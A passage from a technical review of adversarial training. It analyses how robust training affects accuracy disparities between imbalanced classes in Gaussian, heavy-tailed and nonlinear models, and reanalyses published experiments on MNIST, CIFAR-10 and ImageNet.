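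In Hu and colleagues' version of the 52-feature example, all variances are 1, the radius is 0.75, and R is e² (about 7.4), so the threshold, ln R, is 2. Under the ordinary rule, the evidence 2u·x for minority inputs averages 32, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold therefore hardly matters, and the minority's error is 0.009%. The robust rule gives each strong feature a weight of 0.25 and discards the rest. Average evidence for minority inputs falls to 2, exactly the threshold, so the rule misclassifies half of them. The majority's error rises only from 0.001% to 0.003%.

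The same formulas show how the disparity depends on the imbalance ratio:

| R | Minority error, ordinary rule | Minority error, robust rule | Majority error, robust rule | Increase in accuracy disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.007% | 34.8% | 0.02% | 34.8 |
| 7.4 | 0.009% | 50.0% | 0.003% | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0.010% | 61.9% | 0.001% | 61.9 |

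The harm is so large because attacks of this size make the classes almost indistinguishable. At R = 7.4, the best robust rule has an overall error of 11.7% under attack, while a rule that always chose the majority class would have an error of 11.9%. Using the input lowers the error by only 0.2 points, so the best robust rule relies mostly on class frequency, even when nobody is attacking.

Hu and colleagues also connect the shrinking weights to regularised linear regression, which fits a straight-line model while penalising large weights. Their equation for v has the same form as the condition for the best weights in that problem. The attack radius corresponds to the strength of the penalty, and the dual norm measures the size of the weights. An ℓ∞ attack corresponds to the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets small weights to exactly zero. A larger radius therefore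 shrinks the weights as stronger regularisation would, and when classes differ in frequency, smaller weights give class frequency more influence.

### How far the disparity grows with imbalance

For Gaussian data, Hu and colleagues prove that the robust rule has a larger accuracy disparity than the ordinary rule whenever R is above 1. They also prove that the difference grows with R as long as the robust rule misclassifies no more than half of the minority. Past that point, the difference may keep growing, as it does in the table above, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

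The disparity added by robust training cannot keep growing with R, because at high enough R the ordinary rule also fails on the minority. For one coordinate with means of ±1, a standard deviation of 1 and a radius of 0.5, robust training adds 17 points of disparity at R = 2 and 36 at R = 10, but only 10 at R = 100, where the ordinary rule already misclassifies 90% of the minority. A decline in added disparity at high R is therefore compatible with Gaussian data if the classes overlap heavily. Interpreting such a decline requires knowing the minority's accuracy after ordinary training.

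These results concern unaltered inputs, but adversarial training can also make the minority less robust. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) analyses a Gaussian model in which every feature gets the same weight. Its theorem implies that the minority's standard and robust errors both rise with the imbalance ratio. A corollary is that adversarial training leaves the minority less robust than ordinary training does. In the one-coordinate example with means of ±2 and R = 9, adversarial training raises the minority's error under an attack of radius 0.5 from 17% to 22%. Overall robust error still falls because the majority becomes more robust.

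Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Long Tail* that the same mechanism can serve as a remedy, since a larger training radius for the minority and a smaller one for the majority can move the boundary back. If R = 3 in that one-coordinate example, a common training radius of 0.5 gives standard error rates of 5.1% for the minority and 0.9% for the majority. Radii of 0.87 for the minority and 0.13 for the majority put the boundary halfway between the means, and both error rates become 2.3%. However, no pair of radii makes the errors equal in this example once R exceeds about 7.4.

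### Heavy-tailed classes

Hu and colleagues repeat the analysis for ℓ∞ attacks on classes with independent Cauchy features of scale 1. When the classes are the same size, robust training does not reduce accuracy, so any change in disparity must come from class imbalance. Let D be the largest difference between the class means on any one feature, where "mean" refers to the centre of the distribution.

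If R is at least 2 + 4D², both the ordinary and the robust rule assign every input to the majority class. Each has 100% accuracy on the majority and 0% on the minority, so adversarial training adds no disparity.

This cannot happen with Gaussian data because of the tails. Moving past the minority's mean, away from the majority's, increases the ratio of the minority's density to the majority's without limit, so inputs far enough out are more likely to belong to the minority, however rare it is. For two Cauchy densities, the ratio never exceeds about D² + 2. If R is higher than that, the majority is the more likely class everywhere.

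At lower R, robust training can reduce the disparity. Hu and colleagues prove that it raises the majority's error and lowers the minority's, the opposite of the Gaussian result, if the classes are well separated and neither rule assigns every input to the majority. The classes are well separated if the distance that remains between their means after an attack, D − 2ε, is greater than (R + 1)/√R.

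In a Cauchy model with a single feature, D = 10, R = 5 and an attack radius of 2, the ordinary boundary lies 7 units from the majority's centre and 3 from the minority's. Far from its centre, a Cauchy curve falls with the square of the distance, so the boundary divides the space between the centres in a ratio of roughly √R to 1. The attack reduces that space from 10 to 6, and the robust rule divides it into 4.3 and 1.7. Without the attack, each centre is 2 units further from the robust boundary, at distances of 6.3 and 3.7, so the boundary has moved towards the majority. In a Gaussian model, the boundary's distance from the midpoint is inversely proportional to the space between the classes, so an attack that pushes them together moves the boundary towards the minority.

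Hu and colleagues' two theorems leave a range of imbalance ratios uncovered, and there the outcome can be much worse. Keeping D = 10 and a radius of 2, a direct calculation gives these standard errors:

| R | Minority, ordinary rule | Majority, ordinary rule | Minority, robust rule | Majority, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 100% | 0% |
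| 25 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Robust training reduces the disparity from 5.7 points to 3.4 at R = 5, raises it from 12 points to 100 at R = 15, and makes no difference at R = 25. The rise at R = 15 occurs because the robust rule stops predicting the minority class at a lower imbalance ratio than the ordinary rule does. Heavy tails therefore change how disparity varies with imbalance, but they do not reliably protect the minority. Hu and colleagues interpret their experiments on real images partly through these Cauchy results, so the same caution applies there.

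### The effect of a larger training radius

Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), study how increasing the training radius affects unfairness when the test attack stays the same. They measure unfairness by the variance of robust accuracy across classes. With two classes, this is a quarter of the squared difference between their robust accuracies. Their Gaussian model allows the classes to differ in size, in spread and in the distance of their means from zero. Their main theorem states that if the more vulnerable class has at least as wide a spread as the other, the variance of robust accuracy rises as the training radius increases up to the test radius.

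With equal spreads, the result follows from the formula for imbalanced classes. If a fixed test attack reduces the robust rule's signal-to-noise ratio to S′, the two robust errors are Φ(−S′ ± ln R/(2T)), with the plus sign for the minority class. The weights keep their direction in this model, so the training radius affects these errors only through T. A larger radius lowers T, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's.

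Consider again one coordinate with means of ±2, a standard deviation of 1 and R = 9, now with a test radius of 1:

| Training radius | Minority robust error | Majority robust error | Robustness disparity (points) | Overall robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6% | 6.1% | 27 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 39.5% | 4.2% | 35 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 52 | 7.0% |

Overall robustness improves while the disparity between classes almost doubles, which is the trade-off that Ma and colleagues describe. But robustness improves only when each class is weighted by its size. When both classes are weighted equally, the average error rises from 19% to 28%. This dependence on class size limits how well the equal-spread case can explain their experiments on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size. With equal sizes and equal spreads, the model has no disparity at any radius.

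When the classes have unequal spreads, the theorem holds only if the wider class already has the higher robust error at a training radius of zero. In Xu and colleagues' two-coordinate example, the ordinary rule has a higher robust error on the narrow class (4.3%) than on the wide one (3.7%), because the same attack is larger relative to the narrow class's spread. As the training radius grows from 0 to 0.5, the order reverses. The variance between the two classes' robust errors falls to zero before it rises, whereas the theorem claims that it always rises.

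Hu and colleagues criticise a different theorem in the same paper. The theorem states that adversarial training gives a larger variance of robust accuracy than ordinary training when the spreads are equal and the radii meet certain limits. They object that the proof jumps between two equations without justification, and that its last inequality is false for small radii because a quantity that should be at least 1 is below 1. They say these flaws "undermine the validity" of the findings. Ma and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

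The objection to the inequality is correct, but the theorem's conclusion still holds. Ordinary training has a training radius of zero. When the spreads are equal, any larger radius increases ln R/(2T), which widens the disparity. This argument uses neither of the disputed steps. *CFA* (2023), which proposes calibrating adversarial training for each class, also gives a theoretical argument that strong attacks during training can harm hard classes.

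### Differences in size and spread together

Real datasets can have classes that differ in both size and spread, and Hu and colleagues list the interaction between the two as an open problem. In the formulas for one pair of classes, the effects can cancel. In Xu and colleagues' example, robust training moves the boundary towards the wide class when the classes are equally common. If the wide class is also the majority, the imbalance pushes the boundary the other way. At a ratio of about 5.3 to 1, training with a radius of 0.5 leaves the boundary where it was, with standard errors of 2.3% for the narrow class and 0.5% for the wide one. At 10 to 1, training harms the narrow class, raising its error from 3.3% to 3.8%. If the wide class is the minority, both effects push the boundary towards it. Removing images from one class should therefore have different effects depending on whether that class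 was already the harder one.

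## What theory says once the classifier need not be linear

A robust linear rule can lose accuracy for two reasons. Either no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the data, or a more flexible classifier could be both but a linear one cannot. A deep network can avoid the loss only in the second case. The strong-and-weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues is an example of the first, because their limit on robust accuracy holds for every classifier.

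### A task that defeats only the linear rules

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task in which the accuracy cost comes from restricting the classifier to be linear. The correct label is +1 or −1. Each of the input's n coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate by up to, say, 0.5.

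Suppose there are 40,000 coordinates. Their sum lies on average 800 units to the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so a rule that classifies by the sign of the sum is wrong on 0.003% of unperturbed inputs. But the attacker can move the sum by 20,000 and make the rule wrong on practically every input.

Choosing other weights does not solve the problem, because each coordinate has a mean of only 0.02 towards the correct side, far below the radius, so any weight on it lowers the average margin under attack. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear rule stays above a fixed level, however many coordinates there are. For rules that add up a chosen subset of the coordinates, the robust error plus some fixed power of the standard error is at least 1, so the two errors cannot both be small. With one coordinate, both errors are 49%. With three, the standard error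 is 48.5% and the robust error is 87%. With 101, the standard error falls to 42%, but the robust error is almost 100%.

A nonlinear classifier can avoid the trade-off by first rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer. This undoes the attack completely, so the standard and robust errors are both 0.003%. A network with one hidden layer can do this rounding. Rounding works because the possible values of a coordinate are far apart, so it would not help with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, which vary continuously.

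Robust rules can also be far more complex than this. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, the input is a string of n random bits plus one faint extra coordinate that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier uses the extra coordinate and is always right. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a labelling function that takes time exponential in n to predict noticeably better than guessing. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks.

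### Classes with a gap between them

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on real images because the classes are far apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart in the attacker's norm, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attack moves an input by at most ε, so the input stays within ε of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than ε from every other class. The classifier therefore labels every input correctly, attacked or not.

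To see whether real data meet this condition, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet). The table gives the smallest distance in each case, after they removed a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

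| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training to training, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds 2ε. On MNIST, this would hold even at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

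The last column weakens that conclusion. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the smallest distances shrank, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 still passed the test. A classifier can fit randomly labelled photographs robustly only by memorising them, because random labels have no pattern that would apply to new photographs. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 with true labels to 0.476 with random ones. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is their largest difference at any single coordinate, and two images nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 coordinates.

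The distances also cannot rule out the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Yang and colleagues object that its classes are not separated, because normal distributions have no bounds and therefore overlap. This is true of the distribution, but a sample from it would look separated. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.04 and 50,000 sampled points, the closest two points from different classes are almost certain to be more than 4 units apart. The radius in that example is 0.08, so the sample passes the separation test by a factor of about 25, yet the limit on robust accuracy still applies. Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while their measurements concern particular images. Unless the images are assumed to represent the distribution well, they claim only that high accuracy and robustness should be possible on these test sets.

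### Why training may not find the robust classifier

The classifier in the separation proof depends on every possible member of every class, but a training set contains only some of them. Networks have enough capacity to be robust on the images they are trained on. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, it reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on them.

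With the usual training and test split, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were 93% and 44%. The network had learned a rule that was accurate and robust on the training images but did not generalise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

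Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In their most robust CIFAR-10 network, trained with TRADES, dropout cut the gap from 43 points to 26, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91% to 79%. Robust accuracy on test images rose by less than 4 points, and standard accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

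### How far the best robust boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two classes without assuming a gap between them, and lets the classifier be any region of space. It compares the regions that the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier assign to the same class. Within any bounded part of the space, every point of one region lies within C√ε of the other, where C does not depend on ε. This bound allows boundaries with corners. If the ordinary classifier's boundary is smooth, the distance is at most Cε. Both bounds hold for attacks in any norm.

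The proof starts from the point where the robust region extends furthest past the ordinary boundary, at a distance D. The other class is more common there, by an amount roughly proportional to D, so removing a ball of radius r from the region would correct some errors. It would also create new boundary for the attacker to exploit, with a loss proportional to ε/r. Because the robust region is already optimal, removing the ball cannot reduce the error under attack, so D must be of order ε/r or less. Near a corner, the ball can only be about as large as D, which gives D² of order ε, while beside a smooth boundary it can have a fixed size, which gives D of order ε.

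This greatly improves on an earlier bound by Morris and Murray, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)) in d dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a radius ε of 0.01, that factor is 0.998, so the earlier bound hardly depended on the radius. In the new bound, dimension affects only the constant C.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Morris and colleagues require class densities that vary continuously and are never both zero at the same point. The classes therefore overlap at the boundary, and even the best classifier makes mistakes. The theorem does not cover data with an empty gap between the classes.

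The theorem also bounds the position of the boundary but not the error rate, which depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. For a smooth boundary, a rough estimate of the extra error in a bounded region is of order ε², because the strip between the boundaries has a width of order ε and the class densities inside it differ by order ε. This matches the bound that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found for linear rules. But the constant could be large if many inputs lie near the boundary, and Morris and colleagues do not estimate it for photographs.

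Their version for finite training sets may also need about 1/ε^(3d) examples in d dimensions, because the proof requires examples in every small ball of the space. That is a million examples in two dimensions with a radius of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the number at a radius of 8/255 has more than 13,000 digits. Morris and colleagues suspect that about 1/ε^d examples might be enough, but that number still has more than 4,000 digits. Real images may need far fewer if they occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but the finite-data theorem does not cover that case because it assumes that both classes have positive density throughout a full-dimensional region.

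### A cost that survives unlimited data

Even a slight shift in the decision boundary can reduce accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These transformers are linear in that they omit softmax, the usual nonlinear step in comparing inputs. The transformer receives labelled examples of a new task and one unlabelled input, and predicts the label without changing its parameters. Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ, turned in a random direction. An ℓ2 attacker may alter the unlabelled input.

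The theorem assumes unlimited tasks and examples, enough layers, and a radius smaller than the length of μ. Its result depends on r, the number of different variances the data has (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions in which the class means differ. Under these assumptions, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed positive amount if r is 2 or more. If r is 1, the classes are equally spread in all those directions and standard accuracy does not fall, as in the spherical case of Dobriban and colleagues.

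The best weights explain the condition:

$$\text{ordinary: }\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad \text{robust: }(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. Adding the same τ to every variance changes the relative weights only if the variances differ. Take two independent features with means of 1 and variances of 1 and 4. The ordinary rule gives the noisier feature a quarter of the other's weight and has an error of 13.2%. At a radius of 0.75, the robust rule gives it half the other's weight, and the standard error rises to 14.4%. At a radius of 0.09, the cost is only 0.01 points. The cost is therefore compatible with the theorem of Morris and colleagues, under which the boundary's movement shrinks with the radius but need not be zero.

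Kumano shows, in line with earlier work, that the best robust classifier of any kind for these data is linear. A more flexible network would therefore not lower the robust error, and the loss of accuracy comes from the data. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax on real images. Adversarial training lowered their average standard accuracy by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3 on Caltech-256, though results varied by several points between runs.

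### What networks learn during adversarial training

The theorems on the best possible classifiers do not establish which classifier gradient descent finds. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyzes the training of a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every patch of an image. In the paper's data model, a few patches contain a strong feature of the class, many contain a weak one, and all have added noise. The attack is too small to hide a strong feature but large enough to cancel a weak one.

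Ordinary training mainly learns the weak features, because a filter's early growth depends on the sum of the cubed strengths over all patches. In Li and Li's simulation, 15 weak patches of strength 1 contribute 15 to this sum, and one strong patch of strength 2 contributes 8. By the theorem, the trained network is almost always right on unaltered inputs and almost always wrong under attack.

Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network relies on the weak features, the attack cancels them and they stop growing, while the strong features keep growing until they dominate. Li and Li prove that the robust error then approaches zero. The standard error is never higher than the robust error, so it also approaches zero, and adversarial training loses essentially no accuracy in this model.

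The results differ because Li and Li put strong features in every image, and these always match the label, unlike the strong feature of Tsipras and colleagues. Li and Li found the same shift from weak to strong features in deeper networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but they tracked only which features the networks learned, not whether the strong ones were sufficient. Their proof covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack.

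In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found an even cleaner selection of features in a small network that reconstructs its input instead of classifying it. Of 100 features, 70 were weak, and adversarial training discarded exactly those 70 in all four settings tried.

Under different assumptions about the data, adversarial training can again reduce accuracy on unaltered images or fail to produce robustness on test images. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses classes with two useful features each, where a network must learn both to classify all the unaltered training images. Learning the second feature always lowers the standard training error, but it can raise the robust training error, in which case adversarial training does not push the network to learn it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers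 training sets in which some examples are "unlearnable". The network learns the useful feature but also memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable example, so its robust training error approaches zero while its robust test error stays at about one half or more. This result is closer to Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results than Li and Li's theorem is.

### Unequal classes in the nonlinear theory

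These theories reveal little about which classes lose the most accuracy. Nakkiran, Kumano, and Li and Li all make the classes equally common, and Kumano's two classes are mirror images, so they lose the same amount. The classifier in the separation argument is perfectly accurate on every class. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that average accuracy can conceal failure on a rare class. Morris and colleagues allow classes of different size and shape, but they bound how far the decision boundary moves without calculating each class's error.

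Even so, a small movement of the boundary affects individual classes much more than it affects the average. Inputs on the boundary that minimizes ordinary error are equally likely to come from either class, so a slight shift adds about as many errors in one class as it removes in the other. In the one-coordinate Gaussian example with means of ±2 and R = 9, a radius of 0.05 moves the boundary by 0.014. The minority's error rises by 0.2 points, but the overall error, weighted by class size, rises by less than a thousandth of a point. At a radius of 0.5, the increases are 2.9 points and 0.09 points. For smooth boundaries, one class's error can rise in proportion to ε while the average error rises only in proportion to ε², so a negligible rise in the average does not rule out a noticeable accuracy disparity.

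## Experiments that test the linear predictions on real data

Hu and colleagues' Gaussian theorem predicts that adversarial training adds more accuracy disparity between the classes as the imbalance ratio R rises. They tested this on seven two-class datasets, four of them made of real images. The added disparity grew with R on most of the datasets, including one where a deep network classified photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, it was large at R = 2 and close to zero at R = 10. They attribute this exception to heavy tails, but their measure of tails cannot support that explanation, and a weak classifier accounts for much of the result.

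### How the experiments worked

The four image tasks were 1s against 7s from MNIST, T-shirts against trousers from Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the MNIST format), cats against dogs from CIFAR-10, and cars against edible fruit from ImageNet. Each ImageNet category combined ten of the original classes, with the photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The other three datasets were synthetic, with 10,000 points per class in 100 dimensions. One was Gaussian, one was Cauchy, and one followed the Holtsmark distribution, a stable distribution whose tail index of 1.5 is between those of the other two.

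To create imbalance, Hu and colleagues kept the majority class fixed and removed examples from the other class until R was 2, 5 or 10. On ImageNet the majority had 10,000 training images, so the minority had 1,000 at R = 10. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 4,444 and about 444.

They used linear classifiers on the synthetic data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used a small two-layer network, and for ImageNet they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. At each ratio they trained one classifier normally and six adversarially, using three radii in each of two norms, and averaged the results over five runs. They trained the linear classifiers against a one-step attack and the networks against PGD, with 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

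The radii were a quarter, three eighths and a half of the distance between the two class averages, except for slightly larger ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10. Some were very large. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ radii ran from 0.045 to 0.090 (11/255 to 23/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), while the usual radius is 4/255.

Hu and colleagues report only standard accuracy, so readers cannot tell how robust the adversarially trained models became. Their tables also label the norms inconsistently. The results labelled ℓ∞ in the table of disparities match those labelled ℓ2 in the tables of class accuracies, and vice versa. The numbers below use the labels from the table of disparities. The two norms gave similar patterns on most datasets, so the mix-up has little effect on the conclusions.

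### Where the disparity grew with imbalance

The next table gives the disparity, in percentage points, that adversarial training added at the middle ℓ∞ radius. A negative number means the disparity moved in favour of the class that became the minority at higher ratios.

| Data and model | Ordinary accuracy, R = 1 | Ordinary minority accuracy, R = 10 | Added, R = 1 | Added, R = 2 | Added, R = 5 | Added, R = 10 |
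|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, linear | 100% | 100% | −2 | 20 | 56 | 73 |
| MNIST, linear | over 99% | 97% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear | 98% | about 95% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99% | 95% | 3 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Holtsmark, linear | 82% | 10% | −1 | 28 | 24 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers | 73% | 0% | 2 | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| Cauchy, linear | 51% | 1% | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

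In the first four rows the added disparity rises with R, although only by a few points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the last three it shrinks once R passes 2. The two groups differ because adversarial training can only remove accuracy that the ordinary classifier has. At R = 10, that classifier still recognises at least 95% of the minority in the first group, but 10% or less in the second.

ImageNet is the most important case here because the classifier is a deep network and the data are photographs. At the largest ℓ∞ radius and R = 10, switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered accuracy from 95% to 49% on the minority but only from 100% to 99% on the majority, an added disparity of 45 points.

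The Gaussian formula also describes how the ResNet-18 results change with R. It gives the robust rule's accuracy on the minority class as Φ(S − ln R/(2T)), where S and T are again the rule's signal-to-noise ratios without and with an attack. The balanced results determine S, and the result at R = 10 determines T. The formula then predicts the accuracies at R = 2 and R = 5, which can be compared with the measurements. For ordinary training, S and T are equal, so the balanced results determine both and the result at R = 10 is not needed for the fit. This comparison is this report's own calculation from the published class accuracies.

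| Training on ImageNet | R = 2, measured | R = 2, formula | R = 5, measured | R = 5, formula | R = 10, measured | R = 10, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Smallest ℓ∞ radius | 92% | 93% | 89% | 87% | 79% | fitted |
| Middle ℓ∞ radius | 89% | 89% | 81% | 77% | 64% | fitted |
| Largest ℓ∞ radius | 89% | 85% | 66% | 67% | 49% | fitted |

Every calculated value is within about four points of the measured one. The fitted T falls from 1.14 to 0.93 to 0.75 as the radius grows, as the theory requires. The same calculation for the linear classifier on MNIST at the largest radius gives 96% at R = 2 and 92% at R = 5, against measured values of 95% and 91%.

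The fit is much worse if T is calculated from the radius instead of estimated from the results. When the radius is half the distance between the class averages, an attacker can move both averages to the same point. Two Gaussian classes with equal covariance then become identical under attack, so T is zero and the best robust rule always chooses the majority, even at R = 2. ResNet-18 still recognised 89% of the minority in that situation, so a Gaussian mixture in pixel space greatly overstates the harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that real data may look more like a Gaussian mixture in a network's internal features than in its pixels, which would explain why the curve has the right shape but pixel distances lead to the wrong estimate of the harm.

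Part of the mismatch may come from training, because gradient descent with early stopping evidently did not reach the rule that the theorem describes. On the synthetic Gaussian data, where the theorem's assumptions hold, the largest ℓ∞ radius is big enough to make the classes coincide. At that radius, the best robust rule should get none of the minority right at R = 2, but the trained linear classifiers got between 56% and 73%, depending on which table has the correct norm labels. At R = 10 they matched the theory much better, getting at most 5% of the minority right.

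Deleting minority images raises R, but it also leaves fewer examples of the minority class to learn from. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it covers only the effect of R. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping all the images and giving the majority's errors more weight in the loss. Hu and colleagues did not run one, so some of the 45 points may be due to scarce data.

### The cost in average accuracy

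With balanced classes, adversarial training lowered overall standard accuracy by 1 to 3 points on MNIST, 1 to 5 on Fashion-MNIST, 2 to 5 on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ attacks, and 5 to 26 on the synthetic Gaussian data. At the largest radius, the two ImageNet classes lost nearly equal amounts, with accuracy falling from 99% to 93% for cars and from 99% to 94% for fruit. This agrees with the theorem for equal-sized classes.

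Hu and colleagues noticed that the overall cost tends to shrink as the imbalance grows. On CIFAR-10, under the largest ℓ∞ radius, it fell from 21 points at R = 1 to 4 at R = 2 and zero at R = 10. They attribute this to both kinds of training favouring the majority so strongly at high R that the choice between them hardly matters. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results but not those on ImageNet, where the class accuracies imply an overall cost of 5 to 6 points at every ratio, while the minority's loss grew from 5 points to 46. The minority class has a weight of only one eleventh in overall accuracy at R = 10, so a large loss in that class has little effect on the average.

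### The exception on CIFAR-10

The two-layer network was poor at telling cats from dogs even before adversarial training. With balanced classes, it classified 71% of one class and 74% of the other correctly, where guessing would give 50%. After adversarial training, its overall accuracy was between 52% and 61% in five of the six settings, and in three of those it was little better than guessing. The runs also varied a lot. In one setting, the two class accuracies averaged 19% and 85%, with standard errors of 10 and 8 points.

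The class that lost more accuracy changed with the ratio. When the classes were balanced, adversarial training usually lowered accuracy more on the class that later served as the majority. That class was evidently cats, since Hu and colleagues attribute the result to cats being the harder class. At R = 2, dogs lost more. The ordinary network recognised 33% of them, and in three of the six settings the adversarially trained network recognised none. Linear theory allows for this reversal, because differences in class spread and class size can push the boundary in opposite directions.

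At R = 10 the ordinary network also labelled every dog a cat. Its disparity was already 100 points, so adversarial training could not increase it. Hu and colleagues compare this with their theorem for Cauchy data, in which both rules always choose the majority class once R is high enough. They conjecture that CIFAR-10 has heavier tails than MNIST.

### What the heavy-tailed synthetic data add

The Holtsmark results rise and fall in the same way as those on CIFAR-10. Across the six settings, adversarial training added about 28 to 52 points of disparity at R = 2 in most cases, 19 to 28 at R = 5, and 6 to 10 at R = 10, where the ordinary classifier recognised only 10% of the minority.

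Tails seem to matter here, because minority accuracy fell faster as R grew than overlap alone would imply in a Gaussian model. In a Gaussian mixture with the same balanced accuracy, 82%, the ordinary rule would have a minority accuracy of 70% at R = 2, 50% at R = 5 and 35% at R = 10. The measured accuracies were 60%, 27% and 10%.

The Cauchy run is much less informative because Hu and colleagues based the radii on the distance between the two classes' sample averages, and the average of Cauchy draws does not converge as the number of draws grows. The resulting ℓ∞ radii were 26.5, 39.75 and 53, while the true class centres differ by less than 1 on every coordinate, so no classifier could learn anything useful against such attacks.

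The ordinary classifier did no better on these data, with 51% accuracy at R = 1. Hu and colleagues' description of the classes as barely separable is true only for linear rules. By a rough calculation, the best linear rule would reach about 64% accuracy, while the best rule of any kind would reach about 97% by combining the 100 coordinates nonlinearly. Consistent with the theorem, both classifiers nearly always chose the majority class at high R, but a classifier that had learned only the class frequencies would do the same.

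### Does CIFAR-10 have heavy tails?

To compare the tails of the real datasets, Hu and colleagues first whitened the images of each class. Whitening shifts and rescales the data so that the average is zero, every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. They then counted as outliers the images whose distance from the average exceeded √d, where d is the number of pixel values in an image, and took a larger share of outliers as a sign of heavier tails.

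| Dataset | d | Share beyond √d, first class | Share beyond √d, second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CIFAR-10 has the largest share, which Hu and colleagues present as support for their conjecture. This report's own calculation, below, leads to a different conclusion.

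Suppose the data are exactly Gaussian. The squared length of a whitened point is then the sum of d squared standard normal variables. This sum follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d:

$$\|z\|_2^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_j^2\sim\chi^2_d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2=d$$

When d is large, this distribution is almost symmetric around its mean, so about half of the points lie beyond √d. In many dimensions, this threshold marks the typical distance from the centre rather than a cut-off for unusual points. For d = 3,072, normally distributed data would give a share of 0.497, which is close to CIFAR-10's 0.52.

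Heavy tails would tend to lower the share of images that lie beyond √d. Whitening makes the average squared length d (more precisely, d(n − 1)/n for n images), whatever the shape of the data. If a few images are extremely far out, they account for much of the total, so the rest must lie closer in. For example, if 90% of images have a squared length of 0.5d and 10% have a squared length of 5.5d, the average is d but only 10% lie beyond √d. So the 0.13 for MNIST looks more like a heavy-tailed result than the 0.52 for CIFAR-10.

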